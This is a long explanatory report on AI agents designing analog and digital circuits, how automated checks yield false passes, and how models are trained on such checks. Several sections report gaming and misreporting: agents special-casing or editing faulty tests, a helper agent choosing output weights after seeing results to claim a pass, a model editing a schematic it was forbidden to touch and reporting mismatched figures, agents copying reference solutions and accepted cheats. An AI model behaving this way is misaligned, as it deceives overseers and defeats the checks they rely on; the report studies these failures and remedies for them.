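Yoshioka used one design agent per condition, and the times include pauses when an agent reached its usage limit. The copied floorplan convincingly explains why one layout took one hour instead of nine or eleven, but the difference between nine and eleven hours could easily be chance. The 18.9 hours don't include the time people spent on the original 65-nanometre design.

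### Tracing an eight-decibel loss

In the first layout based on the reference design, the SNDR fell from 66.0 to 57.7 decibels, although the layout passed DRC and LVS. The agent had built each bit from small identical capacitors and centred every group on the same point, a standard arrangement that cancels gradual variations across a chip.

The agent first removed one kind of parasitic at a time from the extracted netlist and reran the simulation each time. Removing the wiring resistance changed nothing, but the performance recovered when the agent removed the capacitance between the wires that switch each bit and the plate that all the capacitors share.

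It then added up this capacitance for each bit. The largest bit, whose capacitors sat close together, had 0.36 femtofarads per capacitor. The smaller bits, whose capacitors were scattered across the array and had longer wires, had 0.44 to 0.67. Adding the same amount to every capacitor would have kept the ratios between bits unchanged, but these unequal additions gave the smaller bits too much weight relative to the largest.

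Suppose every weight on the balance scale below 32 pounds is 10 percent too heavy. For an object just under 32 pounds, the 16, 8, 4 and 1 pound weights stay on, because together they weigh 31.9 pounds, and the reading is 29. At 32 pounds, the largest weight stays on alone and the reading jumps to 32, so no object ever reads 30 or 31. The agent found an error of about three steps at the same place in its converter, where the largest capacitor switches.

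Next, the agent wrote a short Python program that imitated the converter with the extracted weights. The program gave an SNDR of 57.7 decibels, so the uneven weights were enough to explain the whole loss. The agent moved the smaller bits' capacitors into rings around the centre and put the largest bit's capacitors on the outside. The capacitance per capacitor now ranged only from 0.358 to 0.384 femtofarads. Before extracting the new layout, the agent used its program to predict an SNDR of 63.9 decibels, and the circuit simulation then gave 63.6.

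The accuracy of the prediction is the best evidence that the diagnosis was right. A change made for the wrong reason can still improve a circuit, but the result is unlikely to be within 0.3 decibels of a figure calculated beforehand.

Before layout, all three agents were advised to "equalize the wiring conditions of all unit capacitors", so Yoshioka is too generous in crediting the agent with working out for itself that the wiring of every capacitor must match. The agent had followed the advice about centring but neglected the part about wiring. It had also been instructed to change one thing at a time. Its own contribution was to measure the harm done by neglecting the wiring advice and find a placement that satisfied both parts. A script that compared the wiring capacitance of each bit could have caught the problem before any simulation, and Yoshioka recommends writing such checks before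 layout starts.

The agent with only the specification had a harder fault to find. Its comparator's error changed during each conversion, from +2 to −34 millivolts, as the average voltage at the two inputs rose from 0.9 to 1.79 volts. With a 1.8-volt supply, one step of an 11-bit converter is at most about 1.8 millivolts, so the error reached many steps. A constant error would not have harmed linearity, because it would have shifted every reading equally, as Analog Devices' *Understanding SAR ADCs* (2001) explains.

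The agent's first fixes, such as adjusting delays, lowered the SNDR from 52.2 to 47.8 decibels. It then tested one explanation at a time with short simulations and ruled out four of them. The cause was a difference of about half a femtofarad between the stray capacitances at the comparator's two outputs. The stronger helper agent did part of this analysis. Rebuilding the comparator symmetrically helped, and a grounded shield over the output wiring and a changed connection then made the error constant. The SNDR recovered to 61.0 decibels. Yoshioka puts the time for diagnosing and fixing faults after layout at 8 to 14 hours.

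### Passes that did not hold up

The agent with the reference design had reported no loss before it began looking for the lost 8 decibels. Its first result after extraction was 66.99 decibels, a decibel better than the schematic. That should have looked suspicious, because it implied that the converter had no errors except rounding. A perfect 11-bit converter reaches about 68 decibels with a full-range input, and about 67 with the input 1 decibel lower, as in this test.

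The agent had calculated the SNDR of 66.99 decibels from a waveform, not made it up, but the waveform came from a faulty netlist. When Magic, the program that extracted the parasitics, included resistance, it wrongly turned capacitance between two signals into capacitance from each signal to ground. This removed the coupling that was distorting the weights. A netlist that combined resistance and capacitance from separate extractions gave 57.67 decibels. The supervising agent's verification and experiments that changed one thing at a time exposed the mistake. Recalculating the SNDR from the original waveform would not have been enough, because it would have given 66.99 again.

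Two other false passes concerned the layout. A block of logic passed LVS even though some connections were missing, and an exported layout file had no information about its ports, the points where other circuits connect. Repeating the verification and working through the standard checkpoints revealed both problems.

The most questionable pass came just before the deadline, when the helper agent working on the specification-only design reported 61.8 decibels at the typical corner, which would have met the requirement. It reached this figure by changing how it converted the output bits to a number. Normally each bit counts twice as much as the next. The helper agent instead used weights calculated from the extracted capacitances, and it chose them after seeing the results of the frequency analysis.

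Correcting the weights is legitimate if the chip can measure its own capacitors. Analog Devices describes a commercial 16-bit converter, the MAX195, that measures its capacitors over about 14,000 clock cycles and stores the corrections. The agent's converter had no such calibration, so a real chip could not have supplied the weights. The supervising agent rejected the result and evaluated the design with ordinary binary weights, as it had for the other two. With those weights, the SNDR was 59.9 decibels.

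The supervising agent was also a language model, but it worked from raw waveforms, ran the checks itself and used the same rule to read every design's output. It is not known how many false passes it missed.

Yoshioka attributes the project's success to models getting better at long tasks, and says the prompts and the harness were nothing special. The experiment didn't test this, since it didn't include an older model or a run without the supervising agent. Without independent verification, the specification-only design would have counted as a pass at the typical corner, and the agent with the reference design might have stopped at 66.99 decibels.

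### Noise, mismatch and small margins

Nobody has manufactured any of these converters. The simulations left out electrical noise and device mismatch, the small random differences between parts that should be identical. Both are serious problems for this type of converter. Analog Devices notes that mismatch limits practical capacitor arrays to about 12 bits of linearity, and that comparator noise is a concern.

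The design based on the reference appears safer because it has more margin. At the typical corner, its error power could more than double before the design fell to 60 decibels, while the prescribed-procedure design's error power could rise by only a little over half. At the slow corner, the prescribed-procedure design reached 60.14 decibels, and about 3 percent more error power would bring it below 60.

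The same omission affects Yoshioka's comparison with human designs. The comparison uses energy per step, which is a converter's power divided by its sampling rate and its number of effective levels. The agents' two successful designs used 48 and 59 femtojoules per step, while two human designs on SKY130 used 85 and 109. Including noise and mismatch would reduce the number of effective levels and raise the agents' figures. The human designs also differ in resolution and speed, and Yoshioka calls the comparison only indicative.

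Two successes in three attempts at one circuit cannot establish a success rate, especially since a single author reported them and also advised one of the agents. Wong's larger sample of analog designs, about 35 percent of which qualified, is a better guide to how often agents succeed.

### Smaller models on a confidential process

Most commercial manufacturers share their device models and design rules only under a confidentiality agreement. An agent based on a cloud model would send that information to an outside company in its prompts. Yoshioka therefore ran two open models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, on university servers and tested them with a commercial 65-nanometre process.

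| Task | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the schematic of a five-transistor amplifier from a list of its parts | Pass | Pass |
| Find the voltage that sets a given current, and measure the amplifier | Pass | Pass |
| Lay out an inverter | Pass | Fail |
| Repair an amplifier layout with four hidden faults | Pass | Fail |
| Design an amplifier from a specification | Pass | Fail |
| Find and fix three faults in a voltage regulator from its symptoms | Fail | Fail |

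The grading program measured the submitted designs itself instead of using the numbers the models reported. Yoshioka had first tested it on correct solutions, empty submissions and designs with deliberate faults. The correct solutions all passed, and each faulty design failed only the checks it was supposed to fail. In one layout task, MiniMax changed a schematic that it was not allowed to edit. The figures it reported for its amplifier didn't match the grader's measurements.

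The last task was the closest to ordinary repair work. The models learned only that the regulator sometimes failed to start, that its output oscillated under a light load, and that the output sagged when the input voltage was low and the load was heavy. Two of the faults were wrong connections and the third was a wrong component value. Kimi did not repair the circuit within its 90 minutes. The converter agents, with a stronger model, took many hours to diagnose their layouts, so the time limit may explain part of this failure. Yoshioka thinks the leading cloud models would find all six tasks easy, but the confidentiality terms that made the test necessary also rule out testing those models on it.

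## Designs that pass the checks and fail the requirement

False passes, such as those in the converter project, get through gaps in the checks, and these gaps have four main causes.

The specification may be incomplete, as with the two-stage amplifier, where it set no limit on offset. The simulator may be inaccurate, as when a faulty extraction made the converter look nine decibels better than it was. The test may contain the designer's mistake, as when both the circuit and its reference model started the counter at 0 instead of 1.

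The agent may also deliberately exploit the scoring. SPICE, for example, includes an ideal amplifier, a mathematical element that multiplies a voltage by any number and draws no power from the supply. An agent told to use transistors could put this element in the netlist and pass the gain, bandwidth and power checks with a circuit that nobody can manufacture.

The script prints "pass" in every case, so finding the cause requires a record of what the agent did. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not solve the task. They call it a violation only if the record shows that the agent knowingly bypassed the check or misrepresented its work, and gained or tried to gain credit by doing so. When a weak test accepts incomplete work, the pass is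 unearned but isn't a violation. A weak test needs another criterion, while a violation requires closing off the route the agent used.

### Why picking the best design makes it worse

A small gap between the check and the requirement does little harm if an agent tries one design, but much more if it tries hundreds and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's amplifier designs meet the specification, and another 1 percent pass only because of an error in the simulator. One in eleven passing designs is then a false pass.

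Suppose also that the false passes score higher than the real ones. This is plausible, because physics limits how good a real amplifier can be, while an error in the simulator may have no such limit. The winner is then a false pass whenever the batch contains at least one. With n candidates, a share p of real passes and a share f of false ones,

share of winners that are false passes = (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − f − p)ⁿ)

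| Candidates | Share of winners that are false passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The agent's average design is the same in every row, and the result doesn't depend on the agent's intent. If the agent stopped at the first design that passed, the share would stay at 9 percent however many it tried. A loop that stops at the required value is therefore safer than one that keeps maximising the score, although the resulting design may have less margin.

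*System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online book on AI-assisted computer architecture, links this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. It warns that automated searches often exploit quirks of the simulator instead of improving the processor. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In several, the system met its objective as written without doing what the developers wanted.

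### A circuit that worked on one chip

Circuit designers met this problem long before language models. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, let an evolutionary algorithm design a circuit and scored every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by loading new data. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) explains that the circuit could use 100 cells and had to tell a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the waves, and each cell responded within nanoseconds, so many people thought the task was impossible.

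The algorithm started with 50 random configurations and tested each on the chip for five seconds. It kept the best one and made the rest of the next generation by combining and slightly changing high-scoring configurations. The score was based on the difference between the average outputs for the two frequencies. A quirk of the measurement gave a little credit to circuits that only copied their input to their output. The search got stuck on these circuits, so Thompson had to correct the score.

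After 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks, the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. It needed only 32 cells, some of which had no connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of similar cases, reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

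The circuit was a success for Thompson, whose experiment was meant to let evolution use the physics of the silicon freely, but it would be a false pass for a company that wanted to sell thousands of copies. The score never required the circuit to work on another chip or in a warmer room. An inaccurate simulator can't be the cause, since the experiment didn't use one. Testing every candidate on five chips at three temperatures would have fixed much of the problem, but running those tests one after another would have taken 30 to 45 weeks.

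### Frostbite on programs it was not tuned for

When agents at the start-up Architect Labs designed a processor called Frostbite, people chose 25 test programs. The agents could use ten of them to tune the design, and the company held out the other 15 for the final evaluation. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) reports that the processor has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the advantage was 6.02 times on the ten tuning programs and 3.83 times on the 15 held-out programs.

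The headline figure of 4.59 matches the geometric mean of all 25 programs, so it includes the ones the agents tuned for. The held-out result of 3.83 is a better guide to how Frostbite would run a new program. If a customer had required a fourfold advantage, Frostbite would have met the requirement on the overall average but not on the held-out result.

Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different programs and the held-out ones may suit the design less. Running an early, untuned version of the processor on both sets would show how much of the difference was there from the start. Architect Labs added five of the held-out programs later. A held-out set gives more protection when its owner fixes the whole list in advance.

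Held-out programs can't reveal an error that affects both sets of programs equally. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, so every power figure comes from a model. Three of the programs run at one sixty-fourth of their usual size, so their data may fit in small local memories that full-sized data would overflow. TechSpot also notes that the rival is a modest core, similar to those that phones use for light background tasks. The agents' early estimates were much worse than the later ones. The team deleted the agents' 141-page specification after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

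### Tests that contradict the specification

Nothing suggests that Frostbite's agents broke a rule. To measure how often agents do, researchers need tasks where it is clear whether a pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks by changing the tests in two existing programming benchmarks. In the "one-off" version, a changed test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 when the specification implies that the function should return 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other. The instructions told the model to follow the specification, so every pass counted as cheating.

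GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the tested input and returned the expected answer (special-casing).

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the conflicting short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 percent to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. One of the looser prompts told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible. That contradiction can't fully explain the high rates, though, because another loose prompt didn't tell the model to pass the tests and still produced a rate above 85 percent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving models a way to flag the problem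 for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested newer Claude models on the short problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 60. None of the models passed a conflicting task, where a single special case isn't enough. Sonnet's 43 percent isn't cleanly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9 percent, because the two studies gave the models different tools and numbers of submissions. Adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to special-case the tests reduced its cheating from 22 to 1 of the same 60 tasks, with no loss on the original, solvable versions.

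Repeated failure doesn't seem to drive this behaviour. Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any test, and the number of failed test runs beforehand didn't distinguish cheating from honest attempts. The agent usually read the faulty test and wrote code to match it. In Zhong and colleagues' study, however, allowing several submissions did raise the average cheating rate, from 33 to 38 percent.

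Agents also cheat on benchmarks that contain no planted contradiction. Luo and colleagues measured the share of passed tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, in which at least one attempt was a violation. The share rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. It was 68 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. A common violation was finding the reference solution in the project's saved history.

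The runs differed in their access to that history and to the internet, so these figures reflect the setup as well as the model. Counting different tasks doesn't fully explain the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 still had a rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work in teams often read each other's code, so one false pass can become an example for the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code to get past that test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted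 it.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains cheats checked by an AI reviewer, nearly all rejected | 34% |

The high rate of cheating with an empty record came from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents working in teams cheated. A similar sentence would look harmless in a circuit agent's instructions.

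An accepted cheat could spread because the label makes it look permitted, or because agents learn a working method from the code. The experiments support both explanations. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the code. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

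Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12 percent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

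How often cheating occurs also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The experiments probably overstate how often models would cheat in ordinary circuit work, because an honest solution could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

A similar problem arose among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a flawed grader accepted false proofs, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents that searched the library for useful techniques found the false proofs. A team of circuit agents with a shared folder of accepted netlists would run the same risk. Vaid's results suggest removing a false pass from the folder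 instead of marking it as rejected, because agents could still copy the method from a marked netlist.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

No single remedy covers all four causes, and each one has a cost.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out checks | Exploiting or tuning to the visible tests | Less feedback for repairs |
| Protected test files | Exploitation by editing the tests | The agent can't correct a faulty test |
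| Recomputation from raw data | False or mistaken reporting of results | Storage and a separate script |
| Deliberately injected faults | Tests that are too weak or share the designer's mistake | One more test run per fault |
| A second simulator | An inaccurate simulator | Licences, setup and computing time |
| Human review of the criteria | An incomplete or misread specification | Expert time |

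Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. A sensible compromise is to let the agent run some of the tests and hold back the others. This protection weakens each time the agent sees the result of a held-back test, because it can then start tuning to that test as well.

Making test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them, but it doesn't prevent special-casing. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study left the test files unedited, so making the files read-only would have stopped none of them.

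Fixing one exploit may also leave another available. One of Luo and colleagues' repairs blocked the original exploit, but agents could still reach the same protected information another way. The researchers therefore gave each repaired task to fresh agents and examined any new passes. After the final repairs, no agent reached the protected information.

The converter's supervising agent used recomputation on waveforms, and Ghosh used it on code. Ghosh copied each agent's files after the agent stopped, ran the tests elsewhere and stored the evidence. Recalculating all 1,275 verdicts in the first main study gave the same results. The whole project cost about $318 in model fees, most of which would have been spent running the agents anyway. Recomputation can't detect a fault in the raw data, such as the converter's faulty netlist.

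Bhadra's audit of testbenches is good evidence that many tests need checking with injected faults. Such an audit is quick if each simulation takes a few seconds, but at ten minutes each, its 775 runs would take more than five days.

Developers can also have agents attack the checks. Luo and colleagues describe a project that tried this on 1,968 benchmark tasks and found that agents could fake a solution to 16 percent of them from the task description alone. On one benchmark, repairing the checks cut the attackers' success rate from 62 percent to zero. A check that withstands these attacks may still miss a fault or trick that nobody tried.

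The evidence for a second simulator is weaker. *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* recommends comparing processor designs across several simulators but gives no measured rate of errors caught. In the best example so far, the converter, a netlist that combined two separate extractions exposed the false 66.99 decibels. Two simulators that use the same device models can still agree on the same wrong answer. A measurement on a real chip avoids that problem but takes weeks, and the result may hold only for that chip in the room where it was tested, as Thompson's circuit shows.

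People have to review the criteria because a program can't detect that a customer forgot to mention the offset. *Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), another chapter of the same online book, suggests judging a check by how much it changes confidence in a decision, divided by its cost. By that measure, an hour of expert review that finds a basic flaw can be worth more than 100 hours of detailed simulation. The chapter recommends more evidence for decisions that are harder to undo, so a team might use light checks while exploring designs and save expert review for the criteria and the final layout.

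### Can a second model check the first?

Expert time is scarce, so many teams use another language model as the reviewer. The objection about shared mistakes applies here too. If each model misses 10 percent of wrong designs and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 percent. But if the second model misses 80 percent of the wrong designs that got past the first, the extra review only reduces the share that gets through from 10 percent to 8 percent.

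The evidence is more encouraging than this objection suggests, at least for deliberate exploitation. Ghosh's judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that had written 47 of the 55 cheats. It caught all 55 and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules applied to a record of the agent's actions caught 27 of the 55 cheats. So a model can recognise its own shortcuts when another copy of it is told to look for them in the code.

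However, these cheats were obvious special cases in short programs. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, model-based reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on larger software projects.

Asking the agent for a final report takes even less effort. When Ghosh did this, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it. This works only when the agent knows about the problem. If it has misread the specification, it will honestly report that the design is correct.

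The input a reviewer receives probably matters as much as the choice of model. Luo and colleagues gave every pass to a second judge, which was told to argue against the first judge's verdict. When the first judge had called a pass legitimate, the second did not see that verdict. Disagreements went to another model and changed the outcome in 7.9 percent of cases. A circuit team could similarly have a second agent write the tests from the specification without seeing the design or the first agent's explanation.

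Both agents could still misread an ambiguous specification, such as the counter's, in the same way. Somebody has to ask the customer.

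## How models and engineers are trained

An engineer who misreads one customer's specification will probably ask more questions about the next one. A language model retains nothing from a mistake like this unless the agent harness saves a note or someone retrains it. Developers train models for circuit work partly by showing them good designs and partly by having them attempt designs that automated checks then score.

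### Eight attempts at one amplifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compares each attempt with the others in its group. When two of eight amplifier designs earn a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. A widely used version also divides these differences by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean:

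advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A pass therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58.

The model writes a netlist one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing designs and lowers it for those in the six failures, in proportion to the advantages. A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, for mathematics. It uses the group's average in place of the second model that an older method trained to estimate how well the first would do, which saves a lot of computing.

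Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If a share p of the designs passes,

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p / (1 − p))

A single pass among eight gets +2.65. If seven pass, each gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

Eight failures still leave every advantage at zero. (The program adds a tiny number to the standard deviation so that it never divides by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are therefore the ones that teach it nothing. Eight passes give no signal either. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one pass and one failure is

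1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 90 percent for a task the model solves a quarter of the time, but only about 8 percent for one it solves 1 percent or 99 percent of the time.

The method also depends on the check giving the same design the same reward. In *SiliconGym*, a training environment for hardware agents, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran four identical copies of a Verilog design that needed an unusual amount of memory to simulate. Three passed, but one failed because the simulations shared memory and the computer ran out. In training, that design would have earned three-quarters of the correct reward. To prevent this, SiliconGym gives each simulation its own memory limit.

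### Partial credit and task difficulty

Some of the eight failed amplifiers may be better than others. Suppose the reward is the gain divided by 10, and four designs have a gain of 5 and four a gain of 9. The rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training now moves the model towards the better designs even though none passed. But rewards of 0.69 and 0.71 would also give advantages of −1 and +1, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences, so a trivial improvement can count as much as a large one.

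*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit to train small models that choose component values for amplifiers. The model changes some values, SPICE returns the gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin, and the model tries again, for up to eight rounds. A design scores less than 1 until it meets all four targets within 5 percent, and then between 1 and 1.5, depending on how much margin it has on those targets.

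An amplifier that doesn't amplify could still earn partial credit for using very little power. SLIC therefore gives no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin unless the gain is above 0 decibels, meaning the output is larger than the input. A similar rule covers badly distorted frequency responses. Removing both rules lowered the final success rate from 87.1 to 82.8 percent. In a separate comparison, a bonus for exceeding the requirements raised success from 76.4 to 84.9 percent, probably because it let the model learn from groups in which every design passed.

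If a model works over several rounds and is rewarded only at the end, training also reinforces a bad change in round 2 that the model repaired in round 5. Xu and colleagues instead have the model propose several changes from the same point, simulate all of them and compare their scores. One of the resulting circuits becomes the starting point for the next round. Choosing it at random from the valid ones led to 87.1 percent success, compared with 66.5 percent for always choosing the highest-scoring one. The random choice probably gave the model more practice in recovering from mediocre designs.

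Some checks are too slow to run on every attempt. *AutoC2V* (2026) describes training for models that translate C++ programs into efficient Verilog. Designs that pass a functional test are scored for quality, and the rest get zero. Synthesizing every design would take too long, so a second model predicts the quality from the Verilog text. Training then gives too much reward to any design whose quality the second model overestimates.

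Quality checks can also be too weak. Zhang and colleagues examined 54 Verilog designs that had passed simulation and appeared to save more than 5 percent of chip area. Stricter checks rejected 31 of them, so a reward based only on simulation and area would have taught the model to design many faulty circuits.

Developers can also improve the signal by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had their model attempt each Verilog task five times before reinforcement learning and discarded the tasks it solved every time. This and other filters reduced the pool from 87,000 tasks to about 3,100. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each mathematics problem up to 256 times to find the limit of what it could solve. They then gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, trained it on problems in a suitable range of difficulty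 and measured the limit again.

### Hardware models before and after training

Zhu and colleagues built their tasks from about 150,000 pieces of Verilog on GitHub. One language model described each piece in words, and another wrote new code from the description. A program then generated a testbench and compared the new code with the original. If the two behaved alike, the description was probably accurate enough to serve as a specification.

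Their model, CodeV-R1, first learned from worked examples written by a larger model, a step called distillation. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for code in the right format that matched the original and 0 for anything else. *SLIC* and *RTL-Interact* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CodeV-R1, used the same order. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, which for SLIC means one run of up to eight rounds.

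| Model and test | Original model | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1, RTLLM v2 | 36.1 | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| CodeV-R1, VerilogEval v2 | 31.3 | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| RTL-Interact (8 billion parameters), CVDP | 17.2 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| SLIC, 35 amplifier types used in training | 2.3 | 26.5 | 87.1 |
| SLIC, 6 other amplifier types | 4.4 | 19.9 | 70.6 |

Worked examples produced most of the improvement in the Verilog models, and reinforcement learning produced most of it in SLIC. CodeV-R1's gain on RTLLM may be partly illusory, because Bhadra found weak testbenches in that benchmark. The testbenches that set the rewards were also imperfect, catching 65 percent of the errors inserted into circuits with memory, compared with 40 percent for testbenches written by a language model.

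CodeV-R1 was trained using checks, but it wasn't taught to run them itself. When Shi and colleagues gave it simulation and other tools, its score on CVDP fell from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. They trained RTL-Interact to test and revise its own designs, giving the highest reward for a correct design that passed its first round of checks. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.7 to 1.7 while accuracy rose. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, accuracy ended at 39.7 percent, almost exactly the same as before reinforcement learning.

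A smaller experiment, on 100 tasks, measured writing and repair separately. Reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate for first drafts, which went from 27 to 26 percent. But when the model received a faulty design and an error report, its success rate rose from 26 to 35 percent. The difference is only nine tasks, but it suggests that training on checks mainly taught the model to use their results.

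SLIC has only four billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own computers and keep confidential process data in-house. On the same tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 90.6 percent of the tasks with familiar amplifier types and 86.2 percent of the tasks with the six other types. SLIC did much worse with a commercial manufacturer's device models, solving 55.8 percent and 49.9 percent, respectively. Xu and colleagues had set the targets using simpler public models, so some targets may have been harder to reach on the commercial process.

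### Anthropic's work with Diode

Anthropic and Diode Computers' work on circuit boards combined an agent's feedback loop with training, testing and human review. Ur Rehman, of Diode, describes how Claude received a chip's datasheet and a few good examples, then drafted a reference design in Zener, Diode's language for describing schematics as code. A reference design is the chip together with the supporting parts it needs. Programs checked the draft and returned serious faults to Claude for correction, and people reviewed the result. The process produced about 250 designs in two weeks.

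This loop improved the designs without changing Claude. Ur Rehman writes that the designs also helped make Claude better at electrical engineering, but doesn't name the training method. Anthropic could have used the designs as worked examples, as automatically scored tasks, or both. The task of listing a chip's supporting parts, which is scored automatically, would suit reinforcement learning, but Anthropic may not have used it that way.

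Anthropic relied on people's judgement to test the result. Electrical engineers preferred Sonnet 4.5's reference designs to those of earlier versions 8 times out of 10, according to daily.dev's summary of Anthropic's post. This shows that the designs improved, but not how many would work when built.

For customers' boards, Claude can also run SPICE simulations and draw on Diode's private library of circuits that have worked in real products. Even with the training and the automated checks, engineers still sign off on every design.

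### How engineers learn

An electrical engineering degree usually combines several years of theory with laboratory work. A student calculates an amplifier's gain, builds the circuit, measures it and tries to explain the difference, often with an instructor nearby. After graduation, the new engineer typically works on small parts of a larger design, such as choosing the capacitors around a regulator or testing a board back from the factory. Senior colleagues question these choices in design reviews. The engineer then finds faults on the bench that nobody caught, such as a regulator that oscillates, and remembers them from having seen them firsthand.

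Psychologists disagree about how much practice of this kind explains expertise. Anders Ericsson, who studied musicians, introduced the term "deliberate practice" for a demanding form of training. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria:

- A qualified teacher designs the training for the individual.
- The learner has a clear idea of the goal.
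- Each attempt gets immediate feedback.
- The learner makes repeated, revised attempts.

A well-run laboratory course can come close to this, but ordinary employment often doesn't. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice". A junior engineer who draws 50 schematics without being told what was wrong with them may learn little from the last 40. A design review works more like a music lesson, because a more experienced person points out the errors and sets the next goal.

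An influential meta-analysis found that practice explained 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music and less than 1 percent in professions. Ericsson and Harwell object that it counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, including work experience. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29 percent of the differences overall, or 61 percent after a correction for measurement error. Their critics reply in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* that Ericsson's original study of violinists doesn't appear to have measured teacher-designed practice either. These findings don't include a figure for circuit designers, but they are a good reason not to treat years of employment as a measure of skill.

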